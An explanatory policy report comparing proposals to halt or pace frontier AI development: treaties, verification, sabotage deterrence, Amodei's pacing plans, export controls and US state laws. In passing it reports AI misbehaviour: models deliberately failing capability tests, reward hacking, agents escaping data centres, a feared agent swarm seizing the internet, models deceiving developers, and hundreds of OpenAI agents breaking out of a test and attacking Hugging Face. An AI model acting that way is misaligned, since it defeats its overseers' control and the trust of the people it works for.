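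MIRI's researchers use a slower rate of improvement, threefold a year, and also conclude that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't think governments should monitor home computers, so they want to ban the research. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview these people, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Large research projects would probably come to light, but MIRI's researchers acknowledge that a few people working on an entirely different kind of AI might not need many colleagues or special chips.

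The ban also gets harder to enforce as AI takes over more of the research. The MIRI draft assumes that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI on their own, so people could safely keep running them. If they could, it warns, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models do, which is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one. If governments agree to a halt only after AI has automated AI research, which company leaders expect by 2028, they will need a much more invasive agreement than the one MIRI drafted.

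Plan A's estimate of breakout time is far longer than the ones in the table. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks that inspectors could account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The table gives the time for one training run by a developer who already knows how to make the model, whereas Plan A's estimate covers the whole route from current AI to superintelligence, including the experiments needed to discover each new method.

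The decade therefore depends on how much a secret project can learn from everyone else, and Plan A makes companies publish their methods. To limit how much this helps a cheater, Plan A gets most of its progress from adding chips, which a project with a fixed hidden stock can't do. A breakthrough could still make the estimate wrong. A reply in the comments on *introduction for and reactions to plan a* argues that big advances that work with little compute have been rare, but MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. A similar advance would shorten the 354-day run to 49 days.

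### Would China comply?

China's record gives good reason to doubt that it would comply with an AI agreement. In 2015, Xi Jinping promised Barack Obama that China would not steal trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. Such attacks fell for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Factories in eastern China also resumed making CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, after the Montreal Protocol had banned it. Outside monitoring of the atmosphere eventually exposed this, and emissions fell again once Beijing enforced the ban. But emissions had been rising for about five years before scientists reported them, and a similar delay would be too long for an AI agreement with a breakout time of one year.

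Secrecy would also help China more than the United States. An American company that broke the rules would have to worry about journalists, lawsuits and employees who talk. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret government data centre would risk prison, and the asylum that the MIRI draft offers whistleblowers would help only those who can leave. The draft's surprise inspections require consensus on an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself.

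Plan A's figure of 98.5% looks especially doubtful for China. Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, so inspectors trying to account for 98.5% of the total would have had to find more than 95% of the smuggled chips, even if they traced every other chip. The smuggled share will fall as China adds chips that are easier to trace. But MIRI's researchers point out that the danger comes from the absolute number of hidden chips, which doesn't fall just because the total grows.

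Supporters can reply that a treaty does not require trust. The AI Futures Project tried to design a deal that would be worth signing even if the other side cheated as much as it could. The MIRI draft lets each country rely on its own spies and satellites, and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Both proposals also compare Chinese cheating under a treaty with the present situation, in which Chinese and American companies are already racing with far more compute than a hidden project would have. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* makes the same comparison and describes the status quo as a collection of covert projects inside companies.

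A treaty could be worth having even if some countries cheated, because a secret project would be slower than today's companies and the treaty would still buy time. This argument is weaker for someone who cares about who builds superintelligence first. A project that would never have caught up in an open race might win if everyone ahead of it had stopped, and nobody would be checking its developers' safety work. China has the same worry about the United States, which left both the Iran nuclear deal and a missile treaty with Russia during Trump's first term.

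Other countries could cheat or refuse to join. MIRI's researchers think that if the United States and China were the only countries to stop, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. Their draft agreement denies chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside it and gives members access to both, so export controls would protect the agreement rather than extend a country's lead.

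### Whether to use AI to solve alignment

The halt and Plan A rest on different ideas about how alignment research would succeed. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve the problem in a decade, but thinks a billion honest AIs, each as good as a human researcher and thinking a hundred times faster, could plausibly do it in a few years. Plan A therefore allows AI to reach the level of top human experts. Developers would keep the AIs in heavily guarded data centres where independently trained AIs watch one another, with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

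MIRI's researchers regard this as an irresponsible gamble. The first AIs capable of useful alignment research might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous if they were misaligned. Developers would also need to know whether the AIs were doing honest work, which is itself part of the alignment problem. The halt avoids this risk but has to last longer, potentially for decades.

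An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. The START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted about three decades in total. The United States left the Iran deal after less than three years. *A short summary of ai 2040 plan a* reports that the AI Futures Project accepts that people should prefer a full stop if they expect the deal to be stable and think more capable AI would be dangerous or of little help. But the AI Futures Project itself thinks a full stop would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

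Neither proposal ensures that people would use the time well. *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a* argues that Plan A does too little to encourage the safety research that the whole plan depends on. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted Plan A.

### If the agreement collapses

A serious problem with Plan A is that ending it early could lead to a much faster intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the plan pauses software progress around 2030 while the world keeps building chips. Total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, an explosion that would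 once have taken a year could take two weeks. If the deal failed in 2040, it could take less than a day.

The project proposes destroying the new chips if the deal fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them. Each country would rather destroy its chips than let the rival take them. Another option is to give the rival control of kill switches. The project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction" and expects it to also deter cheating, because each side would lose a growing share of its economy by breaking the deal.

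The two countries would have to destroy almost all of their compute. If compute had grown ten-thousandfold by 2040 and they destroyed 99% of it, they would still have a hundred times as much as in 2030, and an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster. In the scenario, only a small minority of Americans would have jobs by then, and the government would be paying everyone an income from the wealth that AI produced. A president would be under enormous pressure to find a reason not to destroy the source of that income. Thomas Larsen, another of Plan A's authors, accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if covert projects are a serious threat and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable.

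The MIRI draft guards more carefully against the treaty collapsing. It bans research into better algorithms and chips, and its executive council could cap the number of chips factories make each year. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would probably refuse, so the strength of the exit terms depends on the threat used to enforce them.

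### Force and sabotage

In the MIRI draft, that threat includes war. Members may use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres if there is credible evidence that any country is trying to build superintelligence. They should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first, and they must state publicly what they are attacking and when they will stop. Members also agree in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. MIRI's researchers argue that stating the threat explicitly makes enforcement more predictable.

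Their precedents are less reassuring because none of the targets had nuclear weapons: the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American airstrikes on it in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. North Korea did build nuclear weapons, despite sanctions. A promise not to retaliate would mean little to Chinese or American leaders after missiles had hit one of their data centres, so the draft's strongest enforcement measure is least credible against the two countries that matter most. Plan A puts data centres abroad partly to avoid this problem, since a rival could disable them without attacking the other country's territory.

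The threat of sabotage could also deter states from aggressive bids to dominate AI, without a treaty or inspectors. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which resembles nuclear deterrence. Any state that made such a bid would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, so none should try.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas a saboteur has to act beforehand, using incomplete intelligence about whether a rival is making a bid for dominance or just training its next model. If the saboteur misread the evidence only one time in ten, five ambiguous episodes would have a 41% chance of producing at least one mistaken attack. The threat of sabotage would also encourage governments to bury their data centres or spread them out, which would make any later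 agreement harder to verify. A published treaty limit, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, gives both sides a clearer idea of what would provoke an attack.

Deterrence by sabotage is also meant to prevent one country from dominating, rather than to prevent misalignment. Two countries could stay level while both build systems they can't control, and neither would have a reason to attack until it was too late. If the threat of sabotage works, it may slow AI development as a side effect. It could also make a treaty more attractive, since constant sabotage is a poor alternative for both countries.

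### Monitoring and repression

Enforcing a halt would give governments new powers over their own citizens. Under the MIRI draft, officials would track where AI researchers work, interview them, and place auditors in some organisations. The executive council might also be able to switch off chips remotely. Authoritarian governments could use these powers against dissidents, and democratic ones against companies they disliked.

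MIRI's researchers accept this risk but think the alternative is worse. If a company built an aligned superintelligence under present conditions, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give societies time to prevent that. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict what nuclear scientists can publish, and they suggest keeping the new powers narrow and sharing control of them among countries.

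Their comparison covers only cases in which developers solve alignment, since a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't obey those ten people either. In those cases, the halt would not be needed to prevent a misalignment catastrophe, and citizens would be accepting more surveillance in exchange for a better distribution of power. That may still be a good trade. The extra surveillance would probably change less in China, where the state can already watch its scientists closely, than in the United States. A halt would also stop governments from getting much better AI for surveillance, though they could keep using the models they have.

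Plan A reduces the danger in one respect, because publishing training methods would make it harder for a company or government to build AI that was secretly loyal to it. Customers' conversations would stay private. But the plan also gives officials authority over a large and growing part of the economy. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A lacks actual procedures for making decisions. Without them, it is unclear who could stop a government from abusing that authority.

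### Campaigning for a treaty

How much a treaty would help if it held is a separate question from whether people should campaign for one. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and he puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%. On his figures, the plan would lower the risk by at least 35 percentage points. But the AI Futures Project gives Plan A or something like it only a 5–20% chance of happening. That estimate is not very firm, since Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about it.

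Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a strong treaty by one percentage point, and this lowers the overall risk by 0.35 points, which is a lot for one campaign. But suppose it also raises the chance of a weak treaty by ten points, because governments want to be seen to act. If a weak treaty increases risk by 3.5 points, for instance by reassuring people who would otherwise have demanded more, the benefit disappears. If a weak treaty lowers risk by two points, the campaign's total benefit rises to 0.55 points.

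The effect of weakening a treaty depends on what negotiators remove. Weakening the conditional treaty would probably do the least harm. Without the power to pause development, it would still produce audits, though governments might place too much trust in a system that passed. A halt without its research ban would help at first, then lose its effect as algorithms improved. Plan A is the most dangerous to adopt in part. If governments paused software progress and kept building chips but dropped the plan to destroy them, they would create the conditions for the sudden explosion that Davidson describes.

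Campaigners can reduce this risk by asking for steps that are useful even if no treaty follows. MIRI's researchers outline a staged approach that begins with joint declarations and work on verification, then adds advance notice of large training runs, and reaches binding limits only later. Alexander also defends publishing ambitious plans, arguing that governments adopt whatever is ready when a crisis comes. A plan that few politicians support today could therefore still be valuable, provided the crisis leaves time to use it.

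Kokotajlo no longer thinks the United States should wait for a treaty. He now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to match the rules, partly because Chinese developers depend so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would also slow China.

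## Slowing frontier AI development

Regulating American companies first, as Kokotajlo suggests, could begin with pacing. Pacing lowers misalignment risk if slower progress gives safety researchers useful time, the limit covers the activity that creates the danger, someone can measure whether companies comply, and the developers who slow down aren't overtaken. The heads of the leading American companies have endorsed the idea and Anthropic has delayed a model, but no law yet limits how fast a company may develop AI.

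### Pacing, pausing and banning

A pause stops the training of more capable models for a fixed period or until a condition is met. A ban forbids a kind of AI system. Pacing lets training continue, but more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes pacing as making sure that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm this.

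Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Sanders compares AI development to racing towards a cliff, and argues that the driver should brake, not just ease off the accelerator.

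In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are large, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves China out. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant country would be desirable. If Amodei said no, the main disagreement would be over whether companies can build powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes they can.

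### Four versions of pacing

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. In the first, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and check whether it follows its own safety practices. They would have desks, badges, company laptops and most of the permissions that internal risk teams have, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. They would examine training as well as finished models, which matters for misalignment because a model acquires its aims during training.

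Companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, lists the levels of global agreement Amodei has in mind, from prohibiting certain dangerous uses of AI to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Amodei considers a broad limit on all AI progress much harder, because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

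Amodei's November essay outlined a law for frontier companies only, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes its main terms. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to let evaluators work inside the company. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Two other rules would slow development directly. A much more capable model could not help build the next one for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and regulators could stop companies from passing certain capability thresholds without matching progress on safety. The essay does not give values for these thresholds.

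The Institute for Progress defines pacing as a conditional shift of resources. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to serving customers and building applications, or to making further automation safer.

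OpenAI's version would limit how far AI may exceed human ability. On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on a series of such limits and change them over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

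| Version | What slows down | When the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September | Capability progress in general | Once companies, and later governments, agree on it |
| Amodei, November | Self-improvement, and models whose safeguards lag behind | After each much stronger model, and at capability thresholds |
| Institute for Progress | The riskiest automated AI research | When that research crosses a threshold |
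| OpenAI | Growth beyond human ability | At each agreed limit, until safeguards are adequate |

People who support pacing may want very different policies. The institute says paced AI research could still improve capabilities much faster than today's research does. By contrast, a rule that holds models back until safety catches up would become an indefinite pause if safety never did.

### Whether the time would be useful

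Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, show the failures researchers want to understand. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

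If researchers learn most from models close in ability to the ones they will eventually have to control, that favours slowing development over stopping it, because they would keep getting somewhat stronger models to study. A long halt at today's level would let them study today's failures thoroughly but might teach them little about failures that appear only in more capable systems. Someone who thinks the next few models could be dangerous will still prefer the halt.

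Anthropic tried slowing down on a small scale when it postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the aims were to protect the model's weights (the files a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

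The staff moves are more encouraging, because they show that a delay can free people who would otherwise have been making models more capable. The 18,000 fixes are harder to interpret, because Amodei doesn't say how many were serious. Better security also makes it harder for agents to break out, but it doesn't change their goals. And six weeks is much shorter than the one or two years Amodei was hoping for.

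### How a waiting period limits self-improvement

AI already speeds up AI research. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The fear is that each new model will shorten the time needed to build the next, until humans can no longer follow what is happening. A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company takes 120 days to build a model and each new model halves the time needed for the next. Work on the next model can't begin until the wait is over.

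| Wait after each model | Time to build ten models |
|---|---|
| None | 240 days |
| 14 days | 366 days |
| 60 days | 780 days |
| 90 days | 1,050 days |

Without a wait, the tenth model would take less than six hours to build. The wait has much less effect early on, when building a model takes months anyway. A 14-day wait moves the second model from day 180 to day 194. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and says it may lengthen it. This rule would barely slow the company now but would slow it substantially if self-improvement accelerated sharply.

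In practice the effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working on the next model with the help of older ones. Common Dreams reports that Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits are too short and that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him, because ten generations take less than three years even with a 90-day wait, and a lot could go wrong over that many generations.

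Because the wait applies to a "much more capable" model, a company could also avoid it by improving its models in small steps. The exemption for safety work is hard to police because some of that work, such as using a model to build better tools for testing other models, also helps make those models more capable. Evaluators with access to the company's records could catch the obvious cases.

### Measuring the limit

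Except for fixed waiting periods, every part of these proposals needs a measure of how capable or dangerous a model is. Training compute is the easiest thing to count, but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so a cap at that level would not have stopped most of them.

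OpenAI's suggested yardstick, from its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word. A model that always gives the right word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

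Measuring perplexity takes little compute and doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. But Kaplan objects that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards the attempts that score well. This can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, and it also produces reward hacking. A perplexity limit could therefore steer companies towards the methods most closely linked to misalignment. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on measurement.

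Amodei would have a qualified government agency set capability thresholds instead. This targets the danger more directly but relies on tests that a model may recognise or deliberately fail. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case can't work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would continue dangerous development with official approval. As with a conditional treaty, the danger is smaller if companies must prove that a model is safe than if regulators must prove that it isn't.

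### When only the careful slow down

A voluntary slowdown binds only companies that choose to take part, and only for as long as they choose. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, a decision that critics cited in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). Nine months later it voluntarily delayed a model. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes the company's recent measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

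The industry has at least moved towards a common position. By August 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed July's open letter, which asks the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages of support. The letter asks for the ability to slow down later, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could all sign it. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's proposal after his September essay, and that Altman said OpenAI, too, would admit independent evaluators.

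Turning that support into an agreement is legally risky, because American antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) notes that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that ordered every frontier company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to make an agreement.

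Embedded evaluators are supposed to make promises checkable in the meantime, but Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they can. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn, Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs at the company, and if the company's funders pay them as well as its staff, they will hardly be independent. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron.

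Mowshowitz reports that companies have so far not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. Yet this kind of arrangement produced METR's figure on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which the public needed to know. Evaluators can therefore provide useful information even if they have no power to stop anything. But because a company can ask them to leave, they are a poor substitute for a regulator if it decides to break its commitments.

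Amodei accepts much of this criticism. He wants the law to require compliance, as it does in aviation and medicine, because a single company that broke its voluntary commitments could endanger everyone. At least within the United States, legislation would answer the objection that only careful companies slow down.

### Stockpiled chips and algorithms

If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while a limit holds back their models, AI capabilities can jump suddenly when the limit ends. Davidson's warning about Plan A describes an extreme case, but a slowdown in the US alone could have the same problem.

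Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 1,000 times the compute used to train today's best model, adjusted for efficiency. If training compute grows 4.2-fold and efficiency triples each year, as in the simple model of the lead, developers reach that level in about 33 months. Now suppose the government halts all frontier training for the first 12 months.

| What keeps growing during the halt | Possible jump when training resumes | Delay in reaching the dangerous level |
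|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms | 12.6-fold | None |
| Chips only | 4.2-fold | 5 months |
| Algorithms only | 3-fold | 7 months |
| Neither | None | 12 months |

In the worst case, AI reaches the dangerous level as soon as it would have without the halt, and safety researchers lose a year's worth of intermediate models they could have learned from. They get a year to study existing models, but then face a much bigger jump in capability.

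The full worst case is unlikely. A halt would prevent many of the experiments needed to find better algorithms, and companies that can't train large models would have less reason to buy chips. Developers who suddenly had 12 times as much to work with would also need time to learn how to use it. Still, some progress would probably accumulate during a one-year halt, so it should be counted as a delay of less than a year.

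Pacing leads to a smaller buildup of unused chips and ideas than a halt does, because models keep improving in the meantime and a wait of 60 to 90 days is short. Capability thresholds are more vulnerable to this buildup, since a company stuck at one for two years would still have its chips and its researchers' ideas. The Institute for Progress's plan could even add to the stockpile, because chips moved from research to serving customers earn money for more chips and can be moved back within days.

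How the limit ends therefore needs as much attention as how it begins. A regulator could raise a threshold in small steps and require tests at each one, but only if the regulator is still in place. If a new president or Congress abolished the limit overnight, companies could use everything they had accumulated under it.

### What safety costs in the race with China

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander estimated how much safety rules would cost the United States. For laws that require large developers to publish safety policies and test for catastrophic abilities, he put the cost of testing at about $25 million, at most a thousandth of the $25–75 billion needed to train a model such as GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the real figure closer to 1%. He allowed another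 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and location checks on chips.

Alexander took America's compute advantage over China to be about 10 to 1. If safety rules use up 2% of American compute, the advantage falls to 9.8 to 1. With the growth rates above, that shortens the lead by about three days. He contrasts this with proposals at the time to sell China advanced chips, which could have cut the advantage to about 2 to 1. In the same model, that drop shortens the lead by more than seven months. He concludes that people who oppose safety rules because of China, but support chip sales, have their priorities backwards.

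Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of these points in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but not with the conclusion. He argues that the main drawback of rules is friction, because every extra approval makes an organisation slower to try things. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, and Krishnan thinks it holds the business back by far more than that 2.5% share. He adds that rules tend to accumulate and rarely go away.

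If Krishnan is right that friction slows American research by 10%, the United States would lose about five weeks of progress every year, more than ten times what Alexander's estimate implies. Over several years, that would be a significant loss against a lead of about six months. But Krishnan has no measurement of how much Facebook's lawyers slow the company down, or of how much the proposed AI rules would slow research. He gives a good reason to treat Alexander's 1–2% as a minimum, without showing how much higher the true figure is.

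Both were discussing rules that slow development only as a side effect, whereas pacing slows it on purpose, so Alexander's estimate can't show that pacing would sacrifice little of the country's lead. If every American company delayed its next model by six weeks, as Anthropic has, the country could lose nearly a quarter of that lead. Better security might offset part of the loss. Alexander notes that measures to stop an AI from escaping a data centre also keep spies out, and Anthropic is using some of its delay to work on such measures.

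### Whether pacing protects the leading companies

Karpf observes that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require of others. The Blaze's opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues from the right that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than new competitors. David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

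Amodei's outline exempts smaller companies, which answers part of the objection. The rules would apply to a start-up only once it reached the frontier, when it would probably be spending billions on computing. The effect also depends on the type of rule. Fixed costs such as audits are hardest on the smallest company that has to pay them. But a cap on capabilities holds back the leader and lets others catch up, and a waiting period most hurts the company with the best model to use in developing its successor. Anthropic would therefore be giving something up under these speed limits.

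Anthropic's lobbying is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI says that the company has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Bullock likes the November essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has said that getting his five principles into law will be among his top priorities. If someone in Congress introduces a bill that closely follows the essay, Anthropic's response will be much better evidence of what the company wants than the essay itself.

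### Export controls as a condition of pacing

Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, or Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore calls keeping the lead "as large as possible" a key part of pacing, because it provides "breathing room" (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). He wants the US government to block sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and stop distillation and the theft of model weights. He also argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could leave more room to negotiate limits with China later.

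Neither government has accepted the full plan. President Trump rejected the slowdown, although he and Amodei agree that China must not catch up (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). China's commerce ministry called the September essay "further proof" that the United States seeks technological hegemony in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

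Amodei's argument is sound for domestic pacing if a law or an agreement keeps competition among American companies from using up the extra time. His timing is more doubtful, because he fears that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, but expects the controls to widen the lead over three to five years. Restrictions on chip sales and rentals could help within those 6 to 12 months, but equipment controls would mostly come too late.

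Mowshowitz supports export controls but thinks the United States is further ahead than Amodei assumes, and far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions now. If so, controls would allow a longer slowdown, but Congress could pass a pacing law without waiting for them.

Amodei's argument may fail if export controls make global coordination less likely. Suppose controls add three months to the lead, and each month that American companies use for safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point. The controls then lower the risk by 1.5 points. If a global speed limit on self-improvement would lower it by 15 points, the benefit disappears once the controls cut the chance of such a limit by ten percentage points. Someone who thinks a global limit has only a 5% chance can therefore accept the argument even if controls eliminate that chance, because the loss would be only 0.75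 points. At a 40% chance, the loss could be as large as 6 points. If American companies don't slow down, the extra three months don't improve safety, so nothing offsets any damage to the negotiations.

The damage would also vary with the kind of agreement. Amodei says a deal with China must either be verifiable or be narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give one side a decisive military advantage. A shared ban on using AI to help make biological weapons could probably survive a dispute over chips, because both governments want it. But a limit on the speed of AI self-improvement would require China to stay behind while the United States keeps it short of compute.

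In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) shares Triolo's fear that China might act against Taiwan to stop the United States from gaining a lasting advantage. Amodei's plan would carry less of this risk if Washington said in advance which export controls it would ease in return for a verified limit on AI self-improvement. Amodei has instead urged Washington to maintain export controls while it seeks China's cooperation.

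## Domestic transparency, testing and emergency powers

A law that slowed frontier development would need regulators who know what companies are building and can stop them. Governments can gain this knowledge and power without limiting the pace of AI, and several have started. Three American states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose safety information, the European Union can investigate models and order companies to withdraw them, and in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to take two models offline. The disclosure laws carry little risk but have had little visible effect. The June order worked within hours, but nobody outside the government could check the reasons for it.

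Domestic measures could reduce misalignment risk in four ways, and each needs a different premise to be true.

| What the measure does | Examples | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals danger | Incident reports, whistleblower protection, published safety frameworks | Someone in the company notices the danger, and someone with power acts on the news |
| Checks for danger | Tests of models, audits of companies | The check finds what a model or company would rather hide |
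| Acts on danger | Power to block or withdraw a model | Officials pick the right models, and withdrawal ends the danger |
| Builds expertise | Specialist agencies, committees and staff | Qualified people join, and decision-makers listen to them |

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and the state can penalise them for not following it. Smaller frontier developers have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each new model.

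| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
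| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most useful provision for reducing misalignment risk may be the requirement that large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, because a model can be dangerous inside a company long before its release. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, New York will require these summaries every three months. They will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can keep them confidential, so the public may never see them.

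Illinois protects employees who work on safety if they report a specific and substantial danger to the public. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give the employee who made a report monthly updates on it, and brief directors every quarter.

### Incidents that may not count

The laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. In New York and Illinois, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators there also limited some categories to cases of actual harm and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections.

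No injuries have been reported from the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, so it would probably have to qualify under a separate category, for models that deceive their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Illinois exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and lawyers could dispute whether a hacking test falls under that exemption.

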